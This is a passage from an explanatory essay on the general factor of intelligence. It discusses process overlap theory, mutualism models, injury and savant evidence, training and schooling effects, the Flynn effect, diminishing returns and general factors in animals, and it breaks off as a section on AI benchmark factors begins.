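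The four abilities correlated at 0.66 on average. When Burgoyne and colleagues fitted a general factor, attention control loaded on it at 0.98 and the other three abilities at between 0.72 and 0.81. They then replaced g with attention control in the model. With attention control taken into account, the correlation between reasoning and telling sounds apart fell from 0.58 to a value indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between working memory and reasoning fell from 0.70 to 0.37, so something besides attention connects those two. The correlation between working memory and telling sounds apart went from 0.38 to −0.48, which they could not explain.

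The results may also explain why Spearman found pitch discrimination so closely tied to general intelligence. In these data, the ability to tell sounds apart correlates at 0.83 with attention control, so the boys who did well on his tone test may have done so because they could keep their minds on a dull task.

Attention control looks almost identical to g, with a loading of 0.98, in a battery that included no tests of vocabulary or knowledge. Those tests have some of the highest loadings in ordinary batteries, and Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that adding them might change the result. Attention control is also a factor calculated from several correlated tasks, and could itself have several causes. A 2020 study of 567 young adults by Jessie Martin and colleagues found that maintenance and disengagement each helped predict reading comprehension when the other was taken into account,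 which suggests that they are at least partly separate.

The two groups disagree about what to call g. Kovacs and Conway say that it is only an index, while narrower abilities such as fluid reasoning are real causes of test scores. Burgoyne and colleagues object that in Kovacs and Conway's own model, fluid reasoning draws only on executive processes, as g does, so it is hard to see why only fluid reasoning should count as real. They would be content to treat g as a cause. The objection is good, but whether g is called a cause matters less than whether executive processes can change separately. If they can, they are not one capacity, even if their combined effect is called a cause.

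Process overlap theory implies a much tighter causal constraint than Thomson's theory does. Weak control of attention would limit performance on every task that demands it, and neither a large vocabulary nor a gift for spatial thinking could make up for it. But the constraint would affect some people far more than others. Someone with strong executive processes could be excellent at verbal tasks and still poor at spatial ones, and better attention would not improve her performance on either.

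People can also sometimes get around the limit. When practice makes a simple task automatic, performance on it correlates less with reasoning, presumably because the task no longer takes much attention. Duncan's participants needed only a reminder to stop neglecting the signs. A shopping list similarly helps anyone who forgets what they went out to buy. If the limit came from a single capacity such as neural speed, a reminder would not change it.

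### Abilities that help one another grow

A lake with clear water tends to have more plants, more fish and more kinds of insect than a murky one. Plants help keep the water clear, clear water lets in light for the plants, and both help the fish. An ecologist would therefore not conclude that clear lakes contain more of some single substance.

Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed this example, and the mathematics ecologists use for it, to propose that g arises in the same way. In their theory, which they call mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps others develop. A child with a better memory can learn better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies help her use her memory efficiently. Knowing more words helps her reason about what she hears, and reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

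The growth of each ability follows this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left-hand side is how fast ability i grows. Its present level is xᵢ, and aᵢ is a growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help from other abilities, set for instance by the part of the brain it depends on. The first term on the right makes the ability grow quickly at first and then level off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is how much help a given level of j provides. People differ in K, but M is the same for everyone.

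Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens when each ability equals its own limit plus the help from the others. Written for all the abilities at once, the final levels are

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The growth rates have dropped out, so how fast a child develops has no effect on where she ends up.

With only two abilities we can work this out by hand. Suppose reasoning and vocabulary support each other with M = 0.5. Then final reasoning is its own limit plus half of final vocabulary, and final vocabulary is its own limit plus half of final reasoning. Solving the two equations gives

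reasoning = 1.33 × K(reasoning) + 0.67 × K(vocabulary)

vocabulary = 0.67 × K(reasoning) + 1.33 × K(vocabulary)

A child with a limit of 3 for each ability will end up at 6 on both. If her limit for reasoning were 4 instead, she would reach 7.33 in reasoning and 6.67 in vocabulary. Suppose the two limits vary independently between people and have the same variance. Each final ability then has 1.33² + 0.67² (about 2.22) times the variance of a limit, and the covariance between the abilities is 2 × 1.33 × 0.67 (about 1.78) times the variance of a limit. Dividing the covariance by the variance of an ability gives a correlation of 0.8 between the two abilities, even though their limits are uncorrelated.

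Much weaker links are enough to produce a general factor when there are more abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and M = 0.05 for every link. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted them well. The results looked much the same when they removed the links and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if a single capacity affected every limit.

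Making the links between abilities stronger within groups of four (0.08) than between groups (0.02) produced group factors with a g above them, as in real test batteries. Some links might be negative, perhaps because time spent on chess is time not spent on languages, but making about a fifth of them negative hardly changed the average correlation.

In this model, g does not exist within any individual. One person may do well at everything because her memory had a high limit and raised her other abilities, another because his language had a high limit and did the same, and a third because none of her limits was especially low. A high loading on g can mean either that an ability helps many others or that many others help it, and vocabulary could easily be an ability that many others help.

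### Evidence for and against mutualism

Some facts that fit mutualism also fit its rivals. Test scores from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, which makes sense if early scores depend on growth rates and later ones on limits. But van der Maas and colleagues got the same result when they simulated a single capacity, because it follows from the shape of the growth curve and not from abilities helping each other grow. To reproduce the finding that tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, they had to assume that the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly. This brings back a little of the shared cause that the theory was meant to do without.

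A better test is to follow people over time. Kievit and colleagues studied 784 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 563 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more in vocabulary.

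Cattell's theory gives no reason to expect vocabulary to affect reasoning. He had suggested that people invest their fluid intelligence in acquiring knowledge, so good reasoners should gain more vocabulary, but not the reverse. If both abilities reflected a single capacity, neither should affect the other's growth. Kievit and colleagues compared models of all three theories, and mutualism best described the changes in the two abilities.

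This is good evidence for mutualism, but the study was not an experiment. A good school or an ambitious family might have given some teenagers a large vocabulary before the first test and then improved their reasoning after it. The study also covers only two abilities, at an age when most intellectual growth is over. A more convincing test would be to teach extra vocabulary to randomly chosen children and see whether their reasoning later improved more than other children's.

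In 2014, Gilles Gignac drew another prediction from the theory. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by strengthening one another, g should become stronger as children grow up. He compared test results across age groups and found no such increase, which he took as evidence for a single capacity.

Van der Maas and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their simulations, raising M from 0.05 to 0.065 made g reach full strength very early, before the abilities had grown much, and then stay there. Children old enough to take an intelligence test might already be past that stage. But by the formula for final levels, 16 abilities with links of 0.065 would end up correlating at about 0.99, far higher than the correlations found between real abilities. Those links are also just below 0.067 (one fifteenth), where the abilities in the model help each other so much that they never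 stop growing. A more complicated set of links might do better, but Gignac's result remains a difficulty for the simple version.

The rise in test scores over the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, is also hard to explain. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on tests like Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores have risen by only two or three points in half a century. In the two-ability example, anything that raised the limit on reasoning alone would raise vocabulary half as much as reasoning. Real links between the two must be much weaker than that, or something must have held vocabulary back. The single-capacity theory has the same problem, since a rise in the capacity should have raised vocabulary at least as much as matrix scores. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that environmental changes may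 act on particular processes, but they do not work out the details.

If mutualism is right, what happens to one ability during childhood affects the others. Suppose an illness kept the child with limits of 3 from ever developing any vocabulary. Her reasoning would reach only 3 instead of 6, though nothing was wrong with her capacity for reasoning. There would be no common ceiling, because improving one ability would raise the level the others can reach. Parents and teachers could therefore help a child by starting with any of several abilities, rather than having to improve a single capacity.

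Whether the constraint lasts into adulthood is less clear. Taken literally, the equation implies that an adult who lost much of her vocabulary would slowly lose some of her reasoning too, because her vocabulary would no longer support it. Brain injuries that damage one ability and spare another suggest that this does not always happen. Perhaps abilities depend on one another while they develop but not afterwards. In that case, g in adults would partly reflect how their abilities developed, and changing one ability in adulthood might do little to the rest.

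### Networks that differ from person to person

The original mutualism model by van der Maas and colleagues assumes that the links between abilities are the same in everyone. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues argued that psychologists need models of how thinking works and develops that also explain the patterns in test scores. Alexander Savi and colleagues built on this with a model in which each person has their own network.

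The units in Savi's model are much smaller than abilities. They are single facts and procedures, such as knowing that 7 × 8 is 56 or how to carry a digit, and development consists of acquiring and connecting them. Connected units tend to be learned together or missed together, so a child who understands place value will probably manage long multiplication as well. Connections are more common within a subject than between subjects, so scores also correlate more strongly within a subject than across subjects. This pattern is enough to produce group factors with a g above them. The model also allows early advantages to grow, since a child who has more units has more for new ones to connect to.

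The model fits the broad pattern of the correlations, but so do the others, and testing it properly would require tracking what individual children learn, fact by fact. If the model is right, the causal constraint on a mind is local and differs from person to person. Learning something new would help with whatever it connects to in that person's network, so the same lesson might help one pupil understand algebra and do nothing for another.

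## How much the general factor fixes about one person

Theories of g disagree about its cause, but they all have to account for the same correlations between tests, so we can measure how much knowing a person's g narrows the prediction of their test scores without choosing between theories. Among people with the same g, the standard deviation of scores on a test is the full standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − L²), where L is the test's loading on g. On an IQ-type scale, a typical loading of 0.6 reduces the standard deviation only from 15 points to 12, and a high loading of 0.8 reduces it to 9.

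If a woman's g is two standard deviations above average, her expected score on a test with a loading of 0.6 is 1.2 standard deviations above average, or 118. Among people with her g, the standard deviation of scores is only 0.8 times that of the whole population, so the average score is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, of these smaller standard deviations below her expected score. About 7 per cent of people with her g score below average. With a loading of 0.8, the gap is 1.6/0.6, or 2.67, of the correspondingly smaller standard deviations, and only about 0.4 per cent score below average.

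Suppose she takes ten tests that each have a loading of 0.6 and share nothing except g. She has a 7 per cent chance of scoring below average on each one. Even with a g this high, her chance of scoring below average on at least one is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.933^10).

Her average over the ten tests is much easier to predict, because her strengths on some tests partly offset her weaknesses on others. An average of n such tests correlates with g at √(nL² / (1 + (n − 1)L²)), which is 0.92 for ten tests.

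| What we predict from her g | Correlation with g | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of a below-average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.6 | 118 | 12 | 7% |
| One test | 0.8 | 124 | 9 | 0.4% |
| Average of ten tests with loadings of 0.6 | 0.92 | 128 | 6 | About one in a million |

Real predictions are less precise than this, because we have to estimate her g from test scores and because tests of the same kind share group factors. Still, the arithmetic explains how g can be a good guide to someone's overall performance on a wide range of mental tasks but a poor guide to whether she can read a map.

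### Measurement error in the leftover variation

Some of the variation in test scores that g does not explain is measurement error. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not error. If a test has a loading of 0.6 on g and a reliability of 0.8, then g accounts for 36 per cent of the variance, error for 20 per cent, and real skill unrelated to g for the other 44 per cent.

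Tests vary widely in reliability. In *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025) gave 253 adults four short intelligence tests online. Reliabilities ranged from 0.54 for a test of visual working memory to 0.95 for a timed reasoning test. If both tests had a g loading of 0.6, measurement error would make up nearly three quarters of the variation not explained by g on the first test, but only about a twelfth on the second.

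The researchers also used a model that separates each ability from the error in its measurement. In that model, the four abilities had loadings on g of 0.61 to 0.79, so among people with the same g, each ability would still have a standard deviation of 9 to 12 points. Better measurement would narrow the range a little, but most of the spread seems to reflect real differences in ability. The model may overstate these differences somewhat, because it estimates error from how consistently people did on different parts of a test in one sitting, and so counts the effects of a bad night's sleep as part of their ability.

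### Injuries that remove one ability

Brain injuries are better evidence than loose predictions for whether one ability can change without the others, because an injury changes a mind that was already working. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes three patients in whom a lack of oxygen, for instance during a cardiac arrest, had damaged the hippocampus, which people need to form new lasting memories. Their IQs were 84, 94 and 98, but they scored 57, 63 and 73 on a memory scale where 100 is also average.

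The patients took these tests 9 to 16 years after their injuries, which was plenty of time for their memory loss to weaken their other abilities. It may have done so slightly, since they had 14 to 18 years of education and people with that much usually have above-average IQs. But the average gap between their IQ and memory scores was still nearly 28 points.

The gap can be just as wide in someone whose memory never worked properly. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes KA, a French patient who was severely deprived of oxygen at birth and had memory problems from childhood. As an adult he had an IQ of 97 and a memory score of 53. If memory and IQ correlate at 0.6, only about one in 12,000 healthy people with his IQ would have a memory that bad. His case is hard to reconcile with mutualism, because a poor memory throughout childhood should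 have held back the abilities that memory normally supports. Perhaps he learned words and facts through some other kind of memory.

The IQ scores slightly overstate how well the rest of the mind survives, because the Wechsler IQ does not include a test of remembering new material after a delay, but other tests support the same conclusion. *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories* reports on patients with damage to one part of the hippocampus. The 16 who took tests of delayed verbal recall scored an average of 0.77 standard deviations below normal. The group's scores for intelligence, attention, language and executive function were comparable to those of healthy people.

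Researchers choose such patients because their problems are so selective, so we can't judge from these cases how selective brain damage usually is. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 patients with damage in many different places. They mapped which damage was associated with poor language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability, before and after statistically removing g. Removing g made the maps for different abilities less alike, and in many cases an ability's distinct area appeared only after this step. Some of this was inevitable, since removing g always makes what remains less alike. But the patients' problems had a general part as well as a specific one, and the general part had its own map, so an injury can weaken several abilities at once as well as take away a single one.

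### Savant skills

Savants have an outstanding skill, far above their other abilities. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, the skill is usually in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for a given date). Savants often also have an exceptional memory, but only for material in the same area as the skill. About half of savants are autistic.

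*Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* reports a study of 137 autistic people aged 11 to 55, whose IQ on nonverbal tests averaged 69.9. Using parents' reports and Wechsler subtests, the researchers found an outstanding talent or cognitive skill in 28.5 per cent of them. A talent reported by parents counted only if it was clearly above the person's own general level and above that of other people of the same age.

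We would expect few such talents from g alone. If someone's g is two standard deviations below average, the chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above average on a test with a loading of 0.6 is about one in 30,000. That figure makes the savants seem more surprising than they are, because a talent did not have to be quite that extreme and could be in any of several areas. The participants' IQs also ranged from 28 to 135, so some of the talented ones may have had high general ability. The rate also depends on how talent is defined. In another study in the same summary, which counted any skill that parents thought outstanding for their child's level, 42 per cent of 125 autistic people had at least one.

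A few clear cases are enough to show that a low IQ does not limit every skill. They are weaker evidence about a general capacity, because an IQ test can underestimate someone who has trouble following spoken questions. Years of practice may also make a task like calendar calculation automatic, so that it depends little on attention or reasoning. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, noted that it is not yet clear why some autistic people develop savant skills and others do not.

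### Recognising faces

Some abilities have little to do with g, even in people without any unusual condition. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, used face recognition as their example of an exceptionally specific ability. *Genetic specificity of face recognition* (2015), a study of more than 2,000 twins, reported that the genetic influences on this ability were almost entirely separate from those on other abilities.

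Face memory's correlation with intelligence is higher than researchers once thought, but it is still low. Walker, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities*, pooled 23 samples with 9,062 people and found a correlation of 0.26 after correcting for measurement error. Studies with better intelligence tests tended to find higher correlations, so poor tests probably explain some of the earlier results near zero.

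In the 2025 experiment, Walker, Palermo and Gignac had their 253 participants study six unfamiliar faces from three angles and then pick those faces out of sets of three. Face memory correlated with g at 0.31, again with measurement error removed. At that correlation, knowing someone's g narrows the spread in face memory only from 15 points to 14.3. The woman whose g is two standard deviations above average would have about a one in four chance of being worse than average at remembering faces.

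The participants also took a version of the test with cars instead of faces. Face scores had an average correlation of 0.16 with the four intelligence tests, compared with 0.23 for car scores, even though the face test was more reliable. The difference is small for a sample of this size, but it suggests that memory for faces is more separate from g than memory for other objects. About 2 to 3 per cent of adults have severe difficulty recognising faces despite having no known brain injury, a condition called developmental prosopagnosia.

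### Training working memory

Psychologists have tried to raise intelligence by training working memory, because it is a leading candidate for the general capacity. A common exercise is the dual n-back. A person sees a square move between positions while hearing a series of letters, and has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The exercise gets harder as the person improves.

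*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an experiment in which one group of young adults did 20 sessions of a working memory exercise, another did 20 sessions of an object-tracking exercise, and a third did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own exercise and were still better at it six months later. Neither gained more than the untrained group on tests of fluid intelligence, processing speed, reading or even other kinds of working memory.

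*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a similar outcome from a randomised trial of six weeks of training. Scores on several intelligence tests rose, but not significantly more in people who trained their working memory than in people who did nothing. Taking a test for the second time is probably enough to explain the rise. Without an untrained group, the rise could easily have looked like an effect of training.

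The benefit of working memory training fades quickly as tests become less like the training, according to a meta-analysis of 87 studies summarised in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Compared with people who did some other activity, trainees gained about 0.8 of a standard deviation on the trained task or close copies of it, which would be 12 points on an IQ scale. They gained about 0.3 on other working memory tests, and less than 0.1 on average on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

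People can therefore become much better at one demanding task without becoming better at others. This doesn't settle whether working memory limits intelligence, because the training may barely have enlarged working memory. If the gain of 0.3 was real, and working memory affects reasoning as strongly as the highest estimate of their correlation (0.72) would allow, reasoning should have improved by about 0.2. It improved by less than half of that, which counts somewhat against the idea that working memory limits intelligence. But trainees may have gained the 0.3 by learning tricks for memory tests, such as grouping items.

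### What schooling improves

Schooling has a bigger effect on scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 615,812 people and found that an extra year of education raises scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points. Since clever pupils tend to stay in education longer, they used only studies that had a way to separate the effect of schooling from that of being clever. One of these, by Brinch and Galloway, used a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places. They compared the scores of young men entering military service and estimated that each extra year had added 3.7 points.

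The size of the effect depends on the kind of study. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* gives the meta-analysis estimates as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education, and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It casts doubt on the last estimate, which comes from comparing people who had the same score on an earlier test, because any single score contains error. If two twelve-year-olds get the same score and only one later goes to university, she was probably a little more able than her score suggested, and some of her later advantage would have appeared without university.

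If schooling raises a general capacity, it should raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading on g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary looked for this pattern in 1,091 people from around Edinburgh (*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, 2015). The participants took ten tests at about 70, and most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. After allowing for the score at 11, the researchers compared three models of how schooling affected the later scores: only through g, both through g and directly, or only through direct effects on particular tests.

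The model with only direct effects fitted best. It linked schooling to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering stories. The other three were tests of working memory. In an earlier study of the same people, Ritchie and others had found no relation between schooling and reaction times. These results fit Spearman's 1927 claim that education normally has little if any influence on g.

The case against an effect on g has weaknesses, though. All three models fitted the scores well, and an effect on seven of ten tests is fairly broad. Most of the participants had left school more than fifty years earlier, so an effect on g could have faded. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found a different pattern in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Schooling raised their working memory, crystallised intelligence and fluid intelligence by similar amounts.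 This could mean that schooling raises a general capacity, or that it improves many abilities separately.

The answer also depends on whether g is an index of abilities or a cause of them. If it is an index, improving most of those abilities raises it by definition. If it is a cause, the Scottish results suggest that people can get better at most of the tests without any change in g.

### Rising scores over generations

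The change in whole populations was much larger. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide rise in scores between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 IQ points, with 35 for fluid intelligence and 25 for crystallised. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of about 70. The crystallised figure is much higher than Kovacs and Conway's figures for vocabulary and arithmetic would suggest, so the size of the rise depends heavily on which tests researchers include.

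A rise like this need not affect g. Correlations depend on how people compare with one another, so adding 30 points to everyone's matrix score would leave every correlation unchanged. Within each generation, g would still predict matrix scores equally well, even though the whole population had risen by two standard deviations. A person's g can therefore narrow down where she stands among her contemporaries without fixing how well she or anyone else could do in other conditions.

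Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they think people have become better at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. The best evidence for this is a 2013 meta-analysis, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, which found that gains tend to be larger on tests with lower g loadings. If a general capacity had risen, the gains should have been larger on tests with higher loadings. *To g or Not to g?* also describes a more optimistic interpretation, that better living conditions have let people specialise, so different abilities have risen by different amounts. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports results that fit this view. In Austria between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between tests weakened.

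*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States among the countries where IQ scores have recently stopped rising or have fallen.

### Why g may be weaker among high scorers

Spearman suggested in 1927 that tests correlate less among people with more ability. Psychologists call this his law of diminishing returns, and process overlap theory predicts it too. If he was right, g does not constrain everyone equally, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that it does. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives an example from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split them into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then analysed their scores on seven other tests. One component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance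 among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. Splitting the children by numerical or spatial ability gave similar gaps.

Most of the pooled evidence supports Spearman's law. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, analysed 408 studies published over a hundred years and found that correlations tend to be weaker at higher levels of ability. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little over half of those studies directly confirmed the law. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed only studies with sound methods. These 51 studies, with 264,300 participants, mostly supported the law in both children and adults.

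The general factor may account for more of the variance among less able people, but the difference can easily be too small to detect in a single study. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at 7, 9 and 10. One component accounted for more of the variance in the less able half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant only at 7, and mainly among girls.

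The dispute is mostly about whether features of the tests make g look stronger among low scorers. If a test is too easy, the most able people all score near the maximum, so their scores barely differ and correlate weakly with their scores on other tests. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, identified a problem among low scorers, who include people who were ill, bored or confused by the language of the instructions. These people lose marks on every test, and the most affected do worst on all of them. In a simulation, this was enough to produce the pattern.

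Newer studies do not divide people into groups. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a method that in effect adds a curve to Spearman's equation:

score = loading × g + q × g² + specific part

If q is negative, each further increase in g adds less to the score. With a loading of 0.6 and a q of −0.05, for example, the expected score rises by 0.8 for each unit of g among people two standard deviations below average, but by only 0.4 among people two standard deviations above. This method avoids an arbitrary dividing line, but illness and boredom remain a problem because they could also produce such a curve in Sorjonen and Melin's simulation.

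Even if the pattern is real, it may not much change how well g predicts a person's test scores. If each group's scores in the Irish data are rescaled to a standard deviation of 15, children with the same g would differ on a typical test by 11.3 points in the lower group and 12.0 in the upper one. The two figures could be further apart for people at the extremes of ability, since each group covers a wide range.

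## Whether animals and AI models show a general factor

Almost all the evidence about g comes from humans. If g reflected something every mind must have, other kinds of mind should show it too. Researchers have looked for it in mice, rats, monkeys, apes and, more recently, AI models, and have mostly found positive correlations between tasks. But the meaning of these correlations depends on who was tested, because test-takers that differ in some obvious way, such as species or release date, can produce a general factor that would disappear if they were alike in that way.

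### Individuals and species

Researchers ask two questions about a general factor in animals. The first, which psychologists also ask about people, is whether a mouse that learns one task quickly tends to learn others quickly. The second is whether a species that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. Some researchers write the first kind of general factor as g and the second as G.

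A correlation between abilities across species does not imply one within a species, or vice versa. For example, a zoo might give a memory game and a puzzle box to equal numbers of lemurs and capuchin monkeys. Suppose the lemurs average 40 points on each task and the capuchins 60, with a standard deviation of 10 within each species. Within a species the two scores are unrelated, so a capuchin that opens the box easily is no more likely than other capuchins to have a good memory. If the zoo analyses all the animals together, the scores will correlate at 0.5, entirely because capuchins do better at both tasks.

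Differences between species can also hide a general factor. Suppose instead that the scores correlate at 0.5 within each species, but the lemurs average 60 on memory and 40 on the box, while the capuchins average 40 and 60. The correlation across all the animals would be −0.25. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, discuss a real puzzle of this sort, in which general factors appear among individuals in several species and also among species, but the evidence is ambiguous when researchers mix the two approaches.

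Some of the clearest results from comparing individual animals come from rodents. In studies of mice by Locurto and colleagues, one factor accounted for about 55 to 60 per cent of the variance in test performance. Tasks given to one strain of laboratory rat had g loadings of 0.43 to 0.70. The results for apes are less clear. In 2012 Herrmann and Call looked for chimpanzees that did well at everything and found clusters of abilities instead of a general factor.

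In 2020 Poirier and colleagues pooled the studies of non-human animals and found that cognitive tasks correlated at only 0.18 on average. Two human tests with typical g loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36, which is twice as high. They also found that earlier animal studies had often failed to check the assumptions behind their methods.

A correlation of 0.18 may seem hard to square with a factor that accounts for more than half the variance, but the method explains part of the difference. Many researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that spreads the test-takers out the most. This total includes some of what is specific to each task as well as what the tasks share. For k tasks that all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

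(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.18, the share is 34 per cent, but it would be 20 per cent even if the tasks were uncorrelated. Small samples push the share higher because chance correlations also count towards it.

If the correlation of 0.18 is right, g is a very loose predictive constraint on animals. On a scale like that of IQ, the scores of animals with the same g would have a standard deviation of about 13.6 points on a typical task, compared with 15 among all animals. The true correlations could be stronger, because researchers can't explain a task to a mouse, and a mouse that is frightened or not hungry may fail at something it could do. But fear and hunger could also create a correlation. If bold mice explore mazes in which timid mice freeze, they could score higher on every task without learning any faster.

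The best-known comparison of species used published reports of behaviour rather than tests. In an analysis published in 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland searched some 4,000 papers on primate behaviour for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as nuts in their shells). One component accounted for 47 per cent of the variance across 62 species in these behaviours and three measures of diet and group size. Primate species that often invent new behaviour therefore also tend to use tools and learn from one another. Because the analysis compared species, it doesn't show whether an inventive chimpanzee uses tools better than other chimpanzees do. Related species also inherited much of their behaviour from the same ancestors, so the 62 species provide less evidence than 62 unrelated cases would.

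### Whether an animal's g is general intelligence

Even a strong g among animals might not reflect the flexible thinking that people usually mean by intelligence. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) defined general intelligence broadly, as the ability to reason, learn and behave flexibly. They concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with it, but that researchers still had to show that a statistical factor measures this ability. Researchers had begun to do so in rodents, but had done little such work on primates or birds.

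Burkart and colleagues contrasted general intelligence with a mind made up entirely of modules, specialised mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem. Modules can produce behaviour that looks thoughtful. A digging wasp, for instance, measures a hole before putting a larva and some prey into it, but if something interrupts the measuring, it has to start the whole sequence again. Some birds that store food remember very well where they left it, but this gives them no general advantage at other tasks. They thought that the earliest vertebrates may have had only modules, so anyone who claims that an animal has general intelligence should first rule out this simpler explanation.

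Other researchers replied in the same journal. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated one objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also had concerns about ranking species by ability. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accused Burkart and colleagues of confusing how specialised a mental process is with how scores vary between animals, and argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction that explains nothing about how a mind works or evolved.

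They are right that the two can come apart. Suppose a parasite damages the nervous systems of some wasps in a colony. The infected wasps will navigate, dig and hunt worse than the others, so a general factor will appear even though every wasp has only modules. Flexible minds can also exist without a general factor, as in the town of identical copies. (As with human tests, random correlations can also produce a general factor, as long as they are positive.)

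The objection is less of a problem for the other evidence Burkart and colleagues asked for, which is skills that vary between genetically similar groups. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Since genes can't explain the difference, the tool users must have learned to see sticks this way. This is good evidence of flexible learning, and it does not depend on a correlation between tests.

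### Why evolution might favour either kind of mind

Whether a species evolves general or specialised abilities should depend partly on how predictable its problems are. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that modules are the best solution to problems that stay the same for many generations. Space is always three-dimensional, so an animal benefits from inheriting a fast, automatic way to navigate. A general mechanism would be slower and make more mistakes. Burkart and colleagues add that a general mechanism may need more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy.

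An animal can't rely on an inherited solution to a problem its ancestors never met. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach the meat, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat. Ravens may inherit each of these movements, but they had to combine them in a new sequence. Some solved the problem soon after first seeing it, without gradual trial and error, and others never did. Ravens live in deserted tundra and in cities, so they have more use for such flexibility than a bird with only one habitat and one food.

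Chiappe and MacDonald think humans evolved under similar pressure, because the climate kept changing, sometimes within decades. They also cite a study by Lefebvre and colleagues of unusual ways birds find food, such as triggering the sensors on a bus station's automatic doors, as house sparrows did. Such innovations were reported more often in groups of birds with relatively large forebrains. But this is another comparison between kinds of animal, and does not show that a bird that is good at one task is also good at others.

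A completely general mind would have too many things it could pay attention to and too many things it could do. Evolution can solve this without building a module for every task. In Chiappe and MacDonald's account, hunger gives a child a goal and a way of knowing when she has reached it, but leaves her free to cry, search the kitchen or copy her brother. Burkart and colleagues emphasise learning from others. A young orangutan that pays attention to whatever its mother handles will mostly learn about useful things. Burkart and colleagues also suggest that natural selection for social learning improves the ability to learn alone, because an animal that imitates still has to practise.

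In theory, evolution can improve or remove one part of a modular mind without affecting the others, whereas a change to a general mechanism affects everything that uses it. In practice the difference may be smaller. Burkart and colleagues report that researchers have rarely matched particular behaviours to separate units in the brain, even in invertebrates, and that new abilities mostly reuse existing tissue. A skill can also start out general and become specialised. Someone who has practised algebra for years solves simple equations automatically, with much less effort than it took to learn. General ability might therefore limit what an animal can learn without limiting how well it does what it has already learned.

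Burkart and colleagues conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine general and specialized abilities, in proportions that vary widely between species. If so, evolution can strengthen or weaken a general factor, and there is no reason to expect one in every possible mind.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

AI developers test their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most of these models are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models the way psychologists do in people, by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

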